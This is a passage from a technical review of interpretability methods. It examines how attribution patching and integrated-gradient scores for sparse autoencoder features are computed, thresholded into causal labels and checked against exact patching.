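The slope at the original value can be a poor guide to the rest of the path. In the extreme case it is near zero, and then, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes, the score is small however much the activation matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) and many other papers therefore also use integrated gradients, which replace the single slope with an average along the way from the original value to the replacement value:

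IG = (r − f) · average of ∂m/∂f along the path

With infinitely many points on the path, this is exact for a single feature, because the integral of a slope is the total change. In practice researchers use a handful of points. Marks and colleagues use ten, at

s f + (1 − s) r, for s = 0, 0.1, …, 0.9

so the set includes the replacement value but stops just short of the original. (Their printed formula sums the ten gradients. To get an estimate of the effect, one has to divide the sum by ten.)

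In the two-feature example, the slope for f₂ when its activation is s is 1.6 + 0.96s. The ten values of s average 0.45, so the average slope is 2.032 and the estimated effect of removing f₂ is −2.032. This is much closer to the exact effect of −2.08 than the AtP score of −2.56 is.

The remaining error arises because the points are on average closer to the replacement value, where the slope is lower. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) instead uses the midpoints of the ten intervals, s = 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. These average 0.5, which gives −2.08, the exact value in this example. With T points, the error of the midpoint rule shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with 1/T for rules that use one end of each interval, and both take the same amount of compute.

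Integrated gradients take many more passes than AtP because each point on the path needs its own run. A run that moves an early feature along its path also changes the features after it, so Marks and colleagues can't process two features together if one is downstream of the other. The number of passes therefore grows with the number of steps and the depth of the model. In Pythia-70M, where the attention and MLP outputs of a layer don't affect each other, the 19 dictionaries form 13 groups that must be processed one after another. Ten steps for each group come to 130 forward and backward passes, which is practical for a small model.

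Even 130 passes are enough only if all the features in a group change together in the same runs, which changes what the scores mean. Suppose f₁ and f₂ shrink to zero together. When each is at a fraction s of its original activation, the slopes are 0.8s and 2.56s, which average 0.4 and 1.28 over the path. The scores become −0.8 for f₁ and −1.28 for f₂, instead of the single-feature effects of −1.6 and −2.08. They now sum to −2.08, the exact effect of removing both features. Shared runs therefore divide the joint effect among the features, whereas separate runs estimate the effect of changing each feature alone. Both versions are called integrated gradients, so the difference is easy to overlook.

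A variant that needs fewer model passes interpolates the prompts instead of the features. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced it for the connections between components. The method blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients at every component. Each run gives gradients for all components, so the number of passes depends on the number of blends and not on the model's depth. However, each gradient comes from a run in which everything else has changed too, so using more blends does not in general make the score converge to the exact effect of changing one component. The method also needs a contrasting prompt whose tokens line up with those of the original, so it cannot be applied directly to ordinary text with zero as the replacement value.

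### Combining tokens and prompts

The formula gives one score per feature, token and prompt. To label the feature, researchers have to combine these scores into a single number, and the result depends on when they take absolute values. Suppose a feature has these scores on two prompts of two tokens each.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Prompt B | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

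Keeping the signs throughout, as Marks and colleagues do for text without a template, gives an average of −0.05. Taking the absolute value of each prompt's sum before averaging gives 0.25. Taking the absolute value at every token before summing and averaging gives 0.65. With a threshold of 0.1, the feature would fail under the signed rule and pass under the other two.

Marks and colleagues keep positions separate only when the prompts share a template, because the fifth token of one ordinary text doesn't correspond to the fifth token of another. On the name-completion task, Elimadi sums signed scores over only the three positions that hold names and the final position, then averages over prompts.

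Whether signed scores cancel also depends on the metric. For example, a plural feature may be active on "The teachers" and inactive on "The teacher", and the data may include this pair in both directions. Replacing the feature's plural value with its singular one favours "is", and the reverse replacement favours "are". If the metric were always log P(are) − log P(is), the two effects would have opposite signs and could cancel. Marks and colleagues instead use the log probability of the verb that fits the contrasting prompt minus that of the verb that fits the original prompt. Reversing the pair reverses this metric, so both effects are positive.

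Cancellation can remain even with a well-chosen metric. Kramár and colleagues measure it with a cancellation ratio,

1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

which is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Applied to the prompt sums in the table, it gives 1 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.8. They found frequent cancellation among the exact effects of attention components on name completion. Because imprecise estimates could make it worse and hide important components, they average absolute scores, as Syed and colleagues also do.

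Sarkar and Deka also average absolute scores. Their formula has no sum over tokens, and they list a "last_token_only" setting, which suggests that each passage contributes a single position.

An average of absolute values is never smaller than the absolute value of the average, so averaging absolute values lets through at least as many features at a given threshold. This suits Kramár and colleagues, who use the scores to choose candidates for exact patching, which can then expose false positives. It is less suitable when the score itself decides a feature's label. If a feature's true effect is zero and its estimates are off by 0.1 in either direction at random, the signed average approaches zero as prompts are added, while the absolute average stays at 0.1. The signed average is better for measuring a consistent effect in one direction, and the absolute average is better for measuring influence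 in any direction. Reporting both would require no extra model runs.

### When the gradient is zero by construction

Some metrics do not work with the basic formula at all. The most important is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's own original output. Let p be the next-token distribution on the original run and q the distribution after an intervention. The divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

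The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when q = p, so an unaltered run is at the minimum, where the gradient is zero. The derivative with respect to the logit of token j also shows this, since it equals qⱼ − pⱼ, which is zero for every token when the distributions are equal. Every feature's gradient passes through the logits, so every AtP score is zero.

A feature's exact effect on the KL divergence can be nonzero even when attribution patching estimates it as zero. Suppose the original run gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and removing a feature changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence from the original output rises from 0 to about 0.09, but attribution patching from the original run estimates no change.

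Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task metrics such as a difference of logits. Integrated gradients also avoid it, because most points on the path lie away from the minimum. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* presents this as an advantage of its blended prompts, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) gives a version that uses KL divergence as the metric, on the grounds that researchers often evaluate the finished circuit with it too. Researchers who use KL divergence with a single gradient have to take that gradient somewhere other than the original run, and they should report where.

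Sarkar and Deka do not make this clear. In their score, the average of |∂L/∂fᵢ · fᵢ(x)|, L is the KL divergence between "clean and patched output distributions", but they do not specify what the patched run is or at which run they evaluate the derivative. They also give a formula for a whole layer,

(hᶜ − hʳ) ⊙ ∇L, with the gradient at hʳ

where h is the residual stream and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, but they define neither c nor r. The formula matches Nanda's denoising version if c is the clean run and r the corrupted one. In that case the gradient comes from an altered run and need not vanish. But general text has no contrasting prompt, so it remains open what the altered run would be.

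The feature formula fits at least two kinds of altered run. In one, the features are set to zero, and the score estimates the effect of restoring one of them. In another, the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces x, and the score estimates the effect of removing one feature from a model that has already lost the SAE error. A product of activation and gradient would ordinarily be read as the effect of removing a feature from the intact model, which differs from both. If the gradient came from the intact model, the scores would be only zeros or rounding error, which seems unlikely because Sarkar and Deka report that their scores rank features much as exact patching does. The formulas alone do not settle which intervention their causal labels refer to, and their code was not yet public when they wrote the paper.

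## How does a score become a causal label?

For a single set of scores ranked by absolute value, the rules for choosing a threshold differ only in how many of the top scores they keep. The choice of rule matters more when someone applies it to another layer, model or task, because each rule holds a different quantity fixed.

### Rules for choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold in the units of the metric. Marks and colleagues use 0.1 for agreement across a relative clause or a prepositional phrase and 0.2 for the two easier forms of the task. When the metric is a difference of log probabilities, an effect of +0.1 raises the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities by about 11%, and +0.2 raises it by about 22%. For two behaviours they found by clustering text, they use 0.25 for predicting "to" before an infinitive and 0.4 for continuing a numbered sequence. The metric there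 is the negative log probability of the next token, so an effect of 0.4 reduces the token's probability by a third.

Marks and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.1 for the relative-clause task to keep the number of nodes small enough to annotate by hand. These thresholds don't mark where causal influence begins. The resulting circuit has 86 nodes, including SAE errors, and a faithfulness of only 0.21. Different thresholds also make tasks harder to compare. The circuits for the two harder forms share over 85% of their features and overlap less with the circuits for the easier forms. Part of that difference could come from the thresholds, since a feature that scored 0.15 on all four forms would appear in only two of the circuits.

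A percentile rule labels a fixed proportion of the dictionary, such as the top 2% that Sarkar and Deka use, and a top-k rule labels a fixed number of features. Elimadi also counts how many features it takes to reach a given share of the total absolute attribution. For name completion in a version of GPT-2 small, 48 of the 1,612 active features account for half of the total, but reaching 90% takes 343. (This is not 90% of the model's performance, because absolute scores add up even where the effects themselves cancel.)

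Suppose layer A has five features with absolute scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and layer B has five with 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Which layer has more causal features depends on the rule used to label them.

| Rule | Causal features in A | Causal features in B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of at least 0.05 | 3 | 2 |
| Top 40%, or top two | 2 | 2 |
| Smallest set with 80% of total attribution | 1 | 4 |

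The fixed threshold labels more features as causal in the layer with larger scores. The share rule labels more in the layer with more even scores, and the percentile rule always gives a tie.

Researchers can also try many thresholds, measure the faithfulness of the selected set at each one, and report either the whole curve or the smallest set that reaches a target. Marks and colleagues plot such a curve. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does too, selecting nodes on one part of the data and evaluating them on another. This bases the threshold on how faithful the selected features are as a group, but researchers who want a single set of labels still have to choose a target.

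### What a percentile fixes in advance

Sarkar and Deka set their threshold at the 98th percentile of the scores in a dictionary of 16,384 features. This labels the top 2%, or about 328 features, as causal however high or low the scores are. When they recalibrate the threshold at eight layers of Gemma 2 2B, and again on Gemma 2 9B, they get 328 every time. As they acknowledge, the rule forces this result, so the equal counts are not evidence that the layers or the models are alike.

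Their better evidence comes from counts that the rule does not fix in advance. When they applied the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores, 336 features passed. They also multiplied the thresholds by factors from 0.1 to 10, and the ratio between the two models' counts stayed between 0.95 and 1.00. This suggests that the upper parts of the two score distributions have similar shapes, although the comparison uses only one dictionary from the larger model.

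Another of their comparisons looks like independent evidence but mostly follows from the percentile. They report the share of active features that are not causal, which is 97.95% for the smaller Gemma model and 97.86% for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. If a fraction a of the dictionary is active and the rule labels 2% of the dictionary, this share must be

1 − 0.02/a

With a = 0.975 for Gemma and 0.935 for Llama, the formula gives exactly the reported figures. The close match shows that both dictionaries have few inactive features, and it would appear even if the models' scores were unrelated.

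With a percentile rule, the informative number is the threshold itself. In the smaller Gemma model, it falls from 2.27 × 10⁻⁴ at layer 1 to 1.13 × 10⁻⁵ at layer 23, a factor of 20. A single absolute threshold therefore can't pick out the leading features of every layer. If it suits layer 1, it will miss most of the top 2% at layer 23, and if it suits layer 23, it will let in far more than 2% at layer 1. (One of Sarkar and Deka's captions warns that a fixed threshold over-counts late layers, but lower scores there would lead to an undercount.)

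A fixed threshold is the right choice for finding the largest effects anywhere in the model, even if most of them come from early layers. A per-layer percentile finds the features that matter most within each layer, however small their effects. It is a mistake to use per-layer percentiles and then assume that a causal label implies the same effect size in every layer.

Thresholds may not carry over between experiments on the same layer either. In the comparison with the larger model, the threshold for layer 12 must be at least 4.46 × 10⁻⁵, because 336 features pass that value. In Sarkar and Deka's experiment on dictionary width, the threshold for the same layer and number of features is 3.56 × 10⁻⁶, less than a twelfth as large. Passage length or the choice of dictionary may explain the difference.

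### The test against 56 agreement features

The top 5% of scores on the agreement prompts contained 55 of the 56 agreement features from Pythia-70M. Sarkar and Deka also found 43 of them in the top 2% and 24 in the top 1%. The recall at 5% is less impressive than it looks, because most of the dictionary's 32,768 features had no chance of scoring in the top 5%.

The scores are averages of absolute values, so they can't be negative. The threshold at the 92nd percentile is zero, which means at least 92% of features score zero and at most 2,621 have a nonzero score. The top 5% contains 1,639 features, at least 62% of those with nonzero scores. Its threshold is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and almost all the features it excludes have a score of zero.

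A fairer comparison is with a random selection of features with nonzero scores. There are between 1,639 and 2,621 of these, so the number of agreement features expected by chance is also a range, assuming all 56 have nonzero scores.

| Selection | Features labeled causal | Agreement features found | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 328 | 24 | 7–11 |
| Top 2% | 656 | 43 | 14–22 |
| Top 5% | 1,639 | 55 | 35–56 |

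The top 1% and 2% contain two to three times as many agreement features as expected by chance, so the score ranks these features highly. The top 5% provides little evidence of this. Its recall is high mainly because the prompts are short and similar and activate few features. A percentile of the active features would have made this clear. When the percentile is taken over the whole dictionary, most of its apparent selectivity comes from features that were never active.

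The test is also weaker as a measure of false positives. Of the 328 features in the top 1%, 304 are not among the 56, but some of those 304 may affect parts of the output other than the choice of verb form. Another threshold rule selected the 56 features, so they can't serve as ground truth.

The selection on general text recovered only about two of the 56, which is no better than chance, since a random 5% of the dictionary would contain about three. Sarkar and Deka interpret the causal set on general text as a union of the circuits for many tasks. The result counts against that interpretation for agreement, since such a union should include the agreement features. If each passage contributes only its last token, the selection probably missed these features because verb number matters only when a passage ends just before a verb.

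### When the threshold decides the conclusion

Elimadi's main experiment shows how the choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. Elimadi continues training GPT-2 small in two ways. The standard version trains on ordinary text. The robust version also undergoes adversarial training, in which it learns to predict well while an attack perturbs the token embeddings to make prediction harder. Elimadi then tests which version completes names with a smaller circuit, adding connections between attention heads and MLPs in order of score until faithfulness reaches a target.

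| Faithfulness target | Connections, standard model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model has the smaller circuit at a target of 70%, but at 95% its circuit is eight times as large as the robust model's and includes about half of the graph's 32,491 connections. Elimadi tested only certain sizes, so the circuits that tie at 1,000 may still differ somewhat in size. The advantage of adversarial training at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other adversarially trained models that passed Elimadi's checks and on a second collection of text.

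Elimadi argues that subgraphs below 85% faithfulness reproduce too little of the behaviour to count as circuits, which would make the reversal at 70% irrelevant. This is reasonable, but 85% is itself a threshold. The 86-node circuit for agreement would fall far below it, although Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness somewhat differently.

The feature counts in the same study also depend on the rule, but less strongly. In the robust model, fewer features account for any given share of attribution (43 against 48 for half, and 276 against 343 for 90%), but the features that account for 90% are a slightly larger proportion of its active features (23.1% against 21.3%). Sarkar and Deka's estimate of how the number of causal features grows with dictionary width is more sensitive to the threshold. The number grows 4.35-fold at their calibrated threshold but 21-fold at a tenth of it.

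### Variation between prompts

Even with a fixed rule, a different sample of prompts can produce different labels. Most of the evidence concerns connections, attention heads or neurons, but features are labelled through the same steps of scoring, averaging and selecting. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the exact effects of the connections in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean for these exact effects, and often exceeded the mean for attribution patching scores. Some of the variation therefore comes from the model's behaviour and would remain even with perfect estimates, while the gradient approximation adds more.

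To see how this affects the selected circuit, Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on bootstrap samples of the prompts. Each sample is the same size as the original dataset and is drawn from it with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The team compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections with that index share about 72.

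Circuits from freshly generated datasets were more alike, averaging 0.790, and circuits from paraphrased prompts averaged 0.799. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement prompts, so the two averages cover different tasks and don't show that wording matters less than sampling.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a much larger effect of wording. They extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. An average over both groups would describe a mixture that the model may never use on any single prompt. However, the two harder agreement circuits in Pythia-70M overlapped by 85%, so different sentence structures can also share most of their features. The overlap therefore needs to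 be checked for each task.

Some of the variation comes from the scoring formula, and Wu and colleagues propose a way to reduce it. They start from a variant of integrated gradients that blends two prompts and multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation. Their method, CEAP, instead multiplies the gradient at each blend by the change in activation over that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 to 1 in two steps, and the gradients at the start of the steps are 2 and 0. The older formula gives 1 × 1 = 1, while CEAP gives 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8, because most of the change happened while the gradient was high. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts from the same template, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as the older method's did, and often more.

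Another way to handle variation is to require a unit to pass on many individual prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* selects the top 10% of units on each prompt and keeps those that appear in at least half of these selections. For attention heads and whole MLPs, the units kept make up a median of 88.6% of a single prompt's selection. For neurons, the figure is 3.9%, and it drops to almost zero if a neuron has to appear on 85% of prompts. In most tasks, removing the few recurring neurons still reduced accuracy more than removing random neurons did. Preliminary experiments with features did not yield circuits that were both consistent across prompts and specific to a task.

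Averaging and consensus can give opposite labels. A feature with an effect of 2 on a tenth of the prompts and no effect on the rest has an average effect of 0.2. It would pass a threshold of 0.1 on the average but fail a consensus rule that requires an effect on at least half of the prompts. Averaging works for finding features that matter in some cases, such as a feature for one irregular noun, while consensus is better for finding a mechanism that the model uses throughout the task.

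### Variation between settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the search settings, comparing seven combinations of scoring formula, averaging method and replacement value in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. On a task that requires the model to give a year later than a given one, one combination selected 10 connections and another selected 28, with three in common (a Jaccard index of 0.086). Each circuit disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts, so their performance gave little reason to prefer one to the other.

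On name completion, two of the circuits had an index of 0.071, meaning they shared one connection out of 14. This is weaker evidence of instability than it looks, because the circuits for that task disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. One would not expect two circuits that both fail to reproduce the behaviour to agree on how the model produces it. The circuits for subject–verb agreement failed just as often but were more consistent, with indices of 0.53 or higher against the reference circuit.

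Changing the scoring method can change a circuit more than changing the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares integrated gradients with relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a signal from another attribution technique. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped with an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while circuits found with integrated gradients for different tasks averaged 0.56.

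If a connection survives many pruning settings, its causal label doesn't depend on one particular setting, but this is only weak evidence that the connection has a large effect. *CIRCUS* (2026) pruned a graph under 25 settings and found that 2.5% of the connections survived all of them, while 73% survived fewer than half. The connections that always survived had an average influence score about 70 times that of connections that survived only one setting. But the number of settings a connection survived had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of ablating it.

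### Errors near the threshold

Sampling error matters most for features whose scores are close to the threshold. Suppose a feature's score has a standard deviation across prompts equal to its mean, roughly as Méloux and colleagues found for gradient estimates. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 10% of the mean. If the feature's true average is 5% above the threshold, its measured average will fall below the threshold in about 32% of samples of 100 prompts and about 7% of samples of 1,000. If the true average is 20% above the threshold, this will happen in about 5% of samples of 100 prompts.

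The errors also don't balance out, because there are usually more features just below a threshold than just above it. For example, suppose 100 features have true scores 10% above the threshold and 300 have true scores 10% below it, with a standard error equal to 10% of the threshold. About 16% of each group will score on the wrong side. The causal set loses 16 features and gains 48, so 48 of the 132 features it takes from these two groups have true scores below the threshold.

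A high overall agreement rate can hide disagreement about which features are causal. Sarkar and Deka compared attribution patching with exact patching on 1,000 random features and report a "threshold agreement" of 0.98. If this is the share of features that get the same label from both methods, it is a weak result. With a threshold at the top 2%, only about 20 features count as causal, so a method that labeled nothing causal would also reach 0.98. If each method labels 20 features causal and they disagree on 20 of the 1,000, they have only 10 causal features in common. Precision and recall for the causal features would be more informative.

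*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts knockoffs, a statistical method for choosing a threshold with a known error rate, to sparse autoencoders. The method constructs an artificial copy of each feature that preserves the correlations among features but carries no extra information about the task's labels. The number of copies that score highly indicates how many real features would do so by chance, so researchers can choose a threshold that limits the expected share of false discoveries. However, the procedure tests whether a feature's activation is associated with a task label, and a feature can pass without affecting the model's output. A version for causal labels would need comparison features known to have no effect.

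*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead labels a component as in or out of the circuit only when the result is consistent enough, and otherwise abstains. It repeatedly deletes random examples from the dataset, reruns the search, and records how often each component appears in the result. Each in or out label comes with a guarantee that a limited number of changes to the dataset would not alter it. The guarantee covers stability, not correctness, so a gradient estimate that is wrong in the same way on every prompt can still produce a certified label. The method also doesn't help with the redundant causes that Mueller describes, whose individual effects may be too small to pass any useful threshold.

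### What a report of causal labels should include

Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard index above 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and test others. For feature labels, a careful report would state:

- the metric, prompts, replacement value and method of combining scores;
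- the threshold in the units of the score, as well as the rule that produced it and the number of features that pass;
- how many features have a nonzero score;
- whether the main conclusion changes when the threshold is half or twice as large;
- how often each feature passes when the prompts are resampled;
- exact effects for the features closest to the threshold.

If researchers save each feature's score on each prompt, they can resample the prompts and change the threshold without running the model again. Exact patching requires new runs, but only for the features whose labels are in doubt. Checking 50 features at one token position on 100 prompts takes about 5,000 patched runs, fewer than it would take to patch every active feature on a single relative-clause prompt in Pythia-70M.

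## How well do the scores match real interventions?

Attribution patching is almost exact for small changes to a feature. Causal labels usually refer to larger changes, such as setting a feature to zero. For these, published comparisons with exact patching range from near-perfect agreement to a correlation of 0.19. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers compared, and the rest comes from nonlinear steps later in the model, which a single gradient doesn't capture.

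### Four tests on features

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects on 30 inputs in Pythia-70M. The two agreed well in most of the model, but the estimates were too low for the layer 0 MLP and the residual stream in the early layers. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates in circuit work, because a feature that scores too low is left out of the circuit and nobody examines it.

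Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 24,576 features at layers 5 and 9 of the residual stream. They ran 50 prompts and kept every feature whose exact effect was larger than 10⁻⁸, which left about 2,500 per layer. (The count at layer 9 is exactly 50 per prompt, so these may be pairs of a feature and a prompt.)

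Sarkar and Deka randomly sampled 1,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared their average scores on general text with activation patching results. A figure caption in the same paper also gives correlations for zero ablation and mean ablation, but doesn't describe the design of either test.

Guo and colleagues ran two tests in four models. In the steering test, they added a multiple of a feature's direction at the last token of a prompt in one run and subtracted the same multiple in another. They then compared half the difference between the two outcomes with the prediction. In the ablation test, they set one feature at a time to zero and compared the change with the prediction for each prompt. The table leaves out the steering test because they reported its agreement in a different form.

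| Study and model | Change to the feature | Metric | Correlation with the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang, GPT-2 small | Value from the contrasting prompt | Log probability of the right name | Pearson 0.9999 (layer 5), 0.9996 (layer 9) |
| Sarkar and Deka, Gemma 2 2B | "Activation patching" | KL divergence | Spearman 0.838, and above 0.95 in the top 5% of scores |
| Sarkar and Deka, caption | Zero | Not stated | 0.36 |
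| Sarkar and Deka, caption | Mean | Not stated | 0.19 |
| Guo and colleagues, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B | Zero | Log probability of the right answer | Pearson 0.94 and 0.97 |
| Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Zero | Log probability of the right answer | Pearson 0.60 and 0.57 |

### Why the figures differ

A Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few largest effects, while a Spearman correlation depends only on the ranking and gives every feature the same weight. Suppose one feature has an effect of 10, fifty have an effect of +0.1 and fifty have −0.1. If the estimates are right for the large one but have the wrong sign for all the others, the Pearson correlation is 0.98 and the Spearman correlation is −0.92. A few features often have much larger effects than the rest, so a Pearson correlation of 0.9996 doesn't by itself show that the weaker features have accurate scores. The average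 absolute errors that Zhang and Wang report, 0.00005 at layer 5 and 0.0007 at layer 9, are more informative. With a threshold of 0.1, errors of that size would rarely change a label.

The correlation above 0.95 in Sarkar and Deka's top 5% shows that the high-scoring features are in roughly the right order, but not how many low-scoring features have large effects, since those are outside the top 5%.

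The size of the change matters at least as much. In the steering test, Guo and colleagues began with steps of a quarter of a standard deviation. The score had the right sign for all 380 feature-task pairs, and a straight line through the results had a slope between 0.997 and 1.000. But steps that small typically changed the probability of the answer by less than a tenth of a percent. Any smooth function is close to a straight line at that scale, so the result mainly confirms that the gradients are correct.

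The scores are less accurate for larger steps. When the step equalled the feature's maximum activation, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of pairs, depending on the model and how the features were selected. At five times the maximum, this rose to 39–74%. The ranking also became less accurate. Across 28 combinations of model and task, the feature with the highest score also had the largest steering response in all 28 at a step of one standard deviation, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing a feature at random would be right in about 3.

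Even these figures somewhat overstate the match, because averaging over a step up and a step down cancels one kind of error. In the two-feature example from the section on computing scores, the slope for f₂ is 2.56. Raising f₂ from 1 to 2 increases m by 3.04, and lowering it to 0 decreases m by 2.08. The average of the two changes is 2.56, exactly as the slope predicts, but the prediction for each step is off by 0.48. The steering test therefore can't detect error from simple curvature. Zero ablation changes a feature in only one direction, so its results include that error, which may partly explain the weaker correlations on the Gemma models. The scores still had the right sign in 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, including those on Gemma.

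Sarkar and Deka's low figures are harder to explain. Their score has the form of an estimate for zero ablation, so it should match zero ablation best, but it matches what they call activation patching much better. Sampling error is part of the explanation. They report a p-value of 0.01 for the correlation of 0.36, which implies a sample of only about 50 features and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.09 to 0.58. That interval is wide, but all of it is well below 0.838.

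The metric may account for the rest. Because KL divergence requires a gradient from an altered run, the score may estimate the effect of restoring a feature to a damaged model. The activation patching test may also restore the feature, in which case 0.838 would measure the quality of the linear approximation, and 0.36 would mostly measure how different restoring a feature is from removing it. This is a guess, but either way, a score needs testing against the intervention that its label will be used to predict.

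Rounding can also reduce agreement. Exact patching subtracts two nearly equal outputs, and for a weak feature the rounding error can exceed the effect. Sarkar and Deka ran the Gemma models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that stores numbers between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. This noise would lower the correlation among weak features but not among the strongest, which is the pattern they report. Precision matters even in 32-bit arithmetic. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) propose a correction that reduced error on Gemma 2 9B by 17–26%. When they recomputed the final step of the reference effects in 64-bit arithmetic, the reduction was 10–23%.

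### What a single gradient misses

Changing a feature's activation moves the activation vector along a straight line, so all the error in the feature's score comes from later layers and the metric.

The first-order estimate can be much too small when the attention softmax is saturated, meaning that one token already receives almost all of a head's attention and the softmax is nearly flat. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's raw score is 6 higher than the second's. The first token gets a weight of 0.9975, and the slope of that weight with respect to the difference in scores is only about 0.0025. If an intervention reverses the difference to −6, the weight falls by 0.995, but the estimate is a fall of 0.03. The estimate is too large if the difference starts at 0 and rises to 6. The weight then increases by about 0.5, but the estimate is an increase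 of 1.5, which would take the weight above its maximum of 1.

**Cancellation.** A feature can affect the output by several routes, and the gradient adds them up. Suppose a feature raises the metric by 1.0 through one route and lowers it by 0.8 through another, for a true effect of +0.2. If the estimate for the second route is too strong by a quarter, that route contributes −1.0 and the score is zero. A moderate error on one route has then hidden the feature completely. (This happens within a single prompt, unlike the cancellation between prompts that affects averages of signed scores.)

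**Downstream curvature.** Zhang and Wang treat the problem more generally. If a patch changes the activation vector by δ, the error of the first-order estimate is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation vector, and Φ collects the higher-order terms. H has to describe all the computation between the activations and the metric. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the metric was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates produced errors of over 750%, worse than leaving them uncorrected.

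The formula also helps explain why attribution patching can work better for features than for larger components. If a change to the activation vector is divided into 100 equal parts, each part has a hundredth of the linear effect but a ten-thousandth of the quadratic error, so its relative error is 100 times smaller. Patching an attention head's whole output makes a large change, and a typical feature accounts for only a small share of it. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that the error for the five most important heads averaged 18% of the range of exact effects, while the features on the same task had the tiny errors given above. The advantage is smaller for a feature with an unusually high activation, because patching it makes a larger change.

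Depth matters as well, at least in some models. Zhang and Wang estimated how quickly the curvature itself changes as a head's output moves from its original to its patched value. In GPT-2 small, the median fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Early components have more nonlinear computation ahead of them, which fits the underestimates that Marks and colleagues saw in the early layers of Pythia-70M. Gemma 2 2B showed no such trend. (In graphs that connect features across layers, changes in which later features are active add a further error.)

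### Corrections for saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* to find components that AtP wrongly scores near zero. For attention queries and keys, the vectors that determine where a head attends, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what follows. In the saturation example, it would use the true fall of 0.995 instead of 0.03. AtP* also repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. This addresses cancellation because blocking a layer that carries one of two opposing routes leaves the other route's effect in the score.

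The second change also works for sparse autoencoder features and requires one backward pass per layer. However, it can give a high score to a feature whose effects along different routes really do cancel, so it is better for choosing candidates than for deciding labels. The first change doesn't carry over easily, because a feature in the residual stream can alter the queries and keys of every later head, and recomputing all those attention weights for each feature would take nearly as much compute as patching it.

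GIM, another gradient method, modifies the backward pass through the softmax to counter self-repair. When a head attends less to one token, it attends more to others, and if those carry similar information, the output barely changes. Ordinary gradients reflect this compensation and give the head's input a low score. Whether that score is wrong depends on what it is used for. The exact effect of a single patch also includes the compensation, so a method that removes it will differ from exact patching even when it works as intended.

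The results for GIM are mixed. Zhang and Wang report that it reduced the average error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6% on one set of prompts. On the five most important heads, however, it was worse than plain AtP in 12 of 13 comparisons. Their own version of AtP* reduced the average error to 2.9% on the same prompts, but their description of its two changes doesn't match the method of Kramár and colleagues. Neither Zhang and Wang nor Zhang and colleagues compare relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient altogether, with exact effects.

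### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the quadratic term to the estimate. For a feature with direction v, activation f and replacement value r, the change is δ = (r − f)v, so the corrected score is

(r − f) ∇ₓm · v + ½ (r − f)² vᵀHv

In the two-feature example, m = x₁x₂. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere, so for v₂ = (0.6, 0.8)

v₂ᵀHv₂ = 2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96

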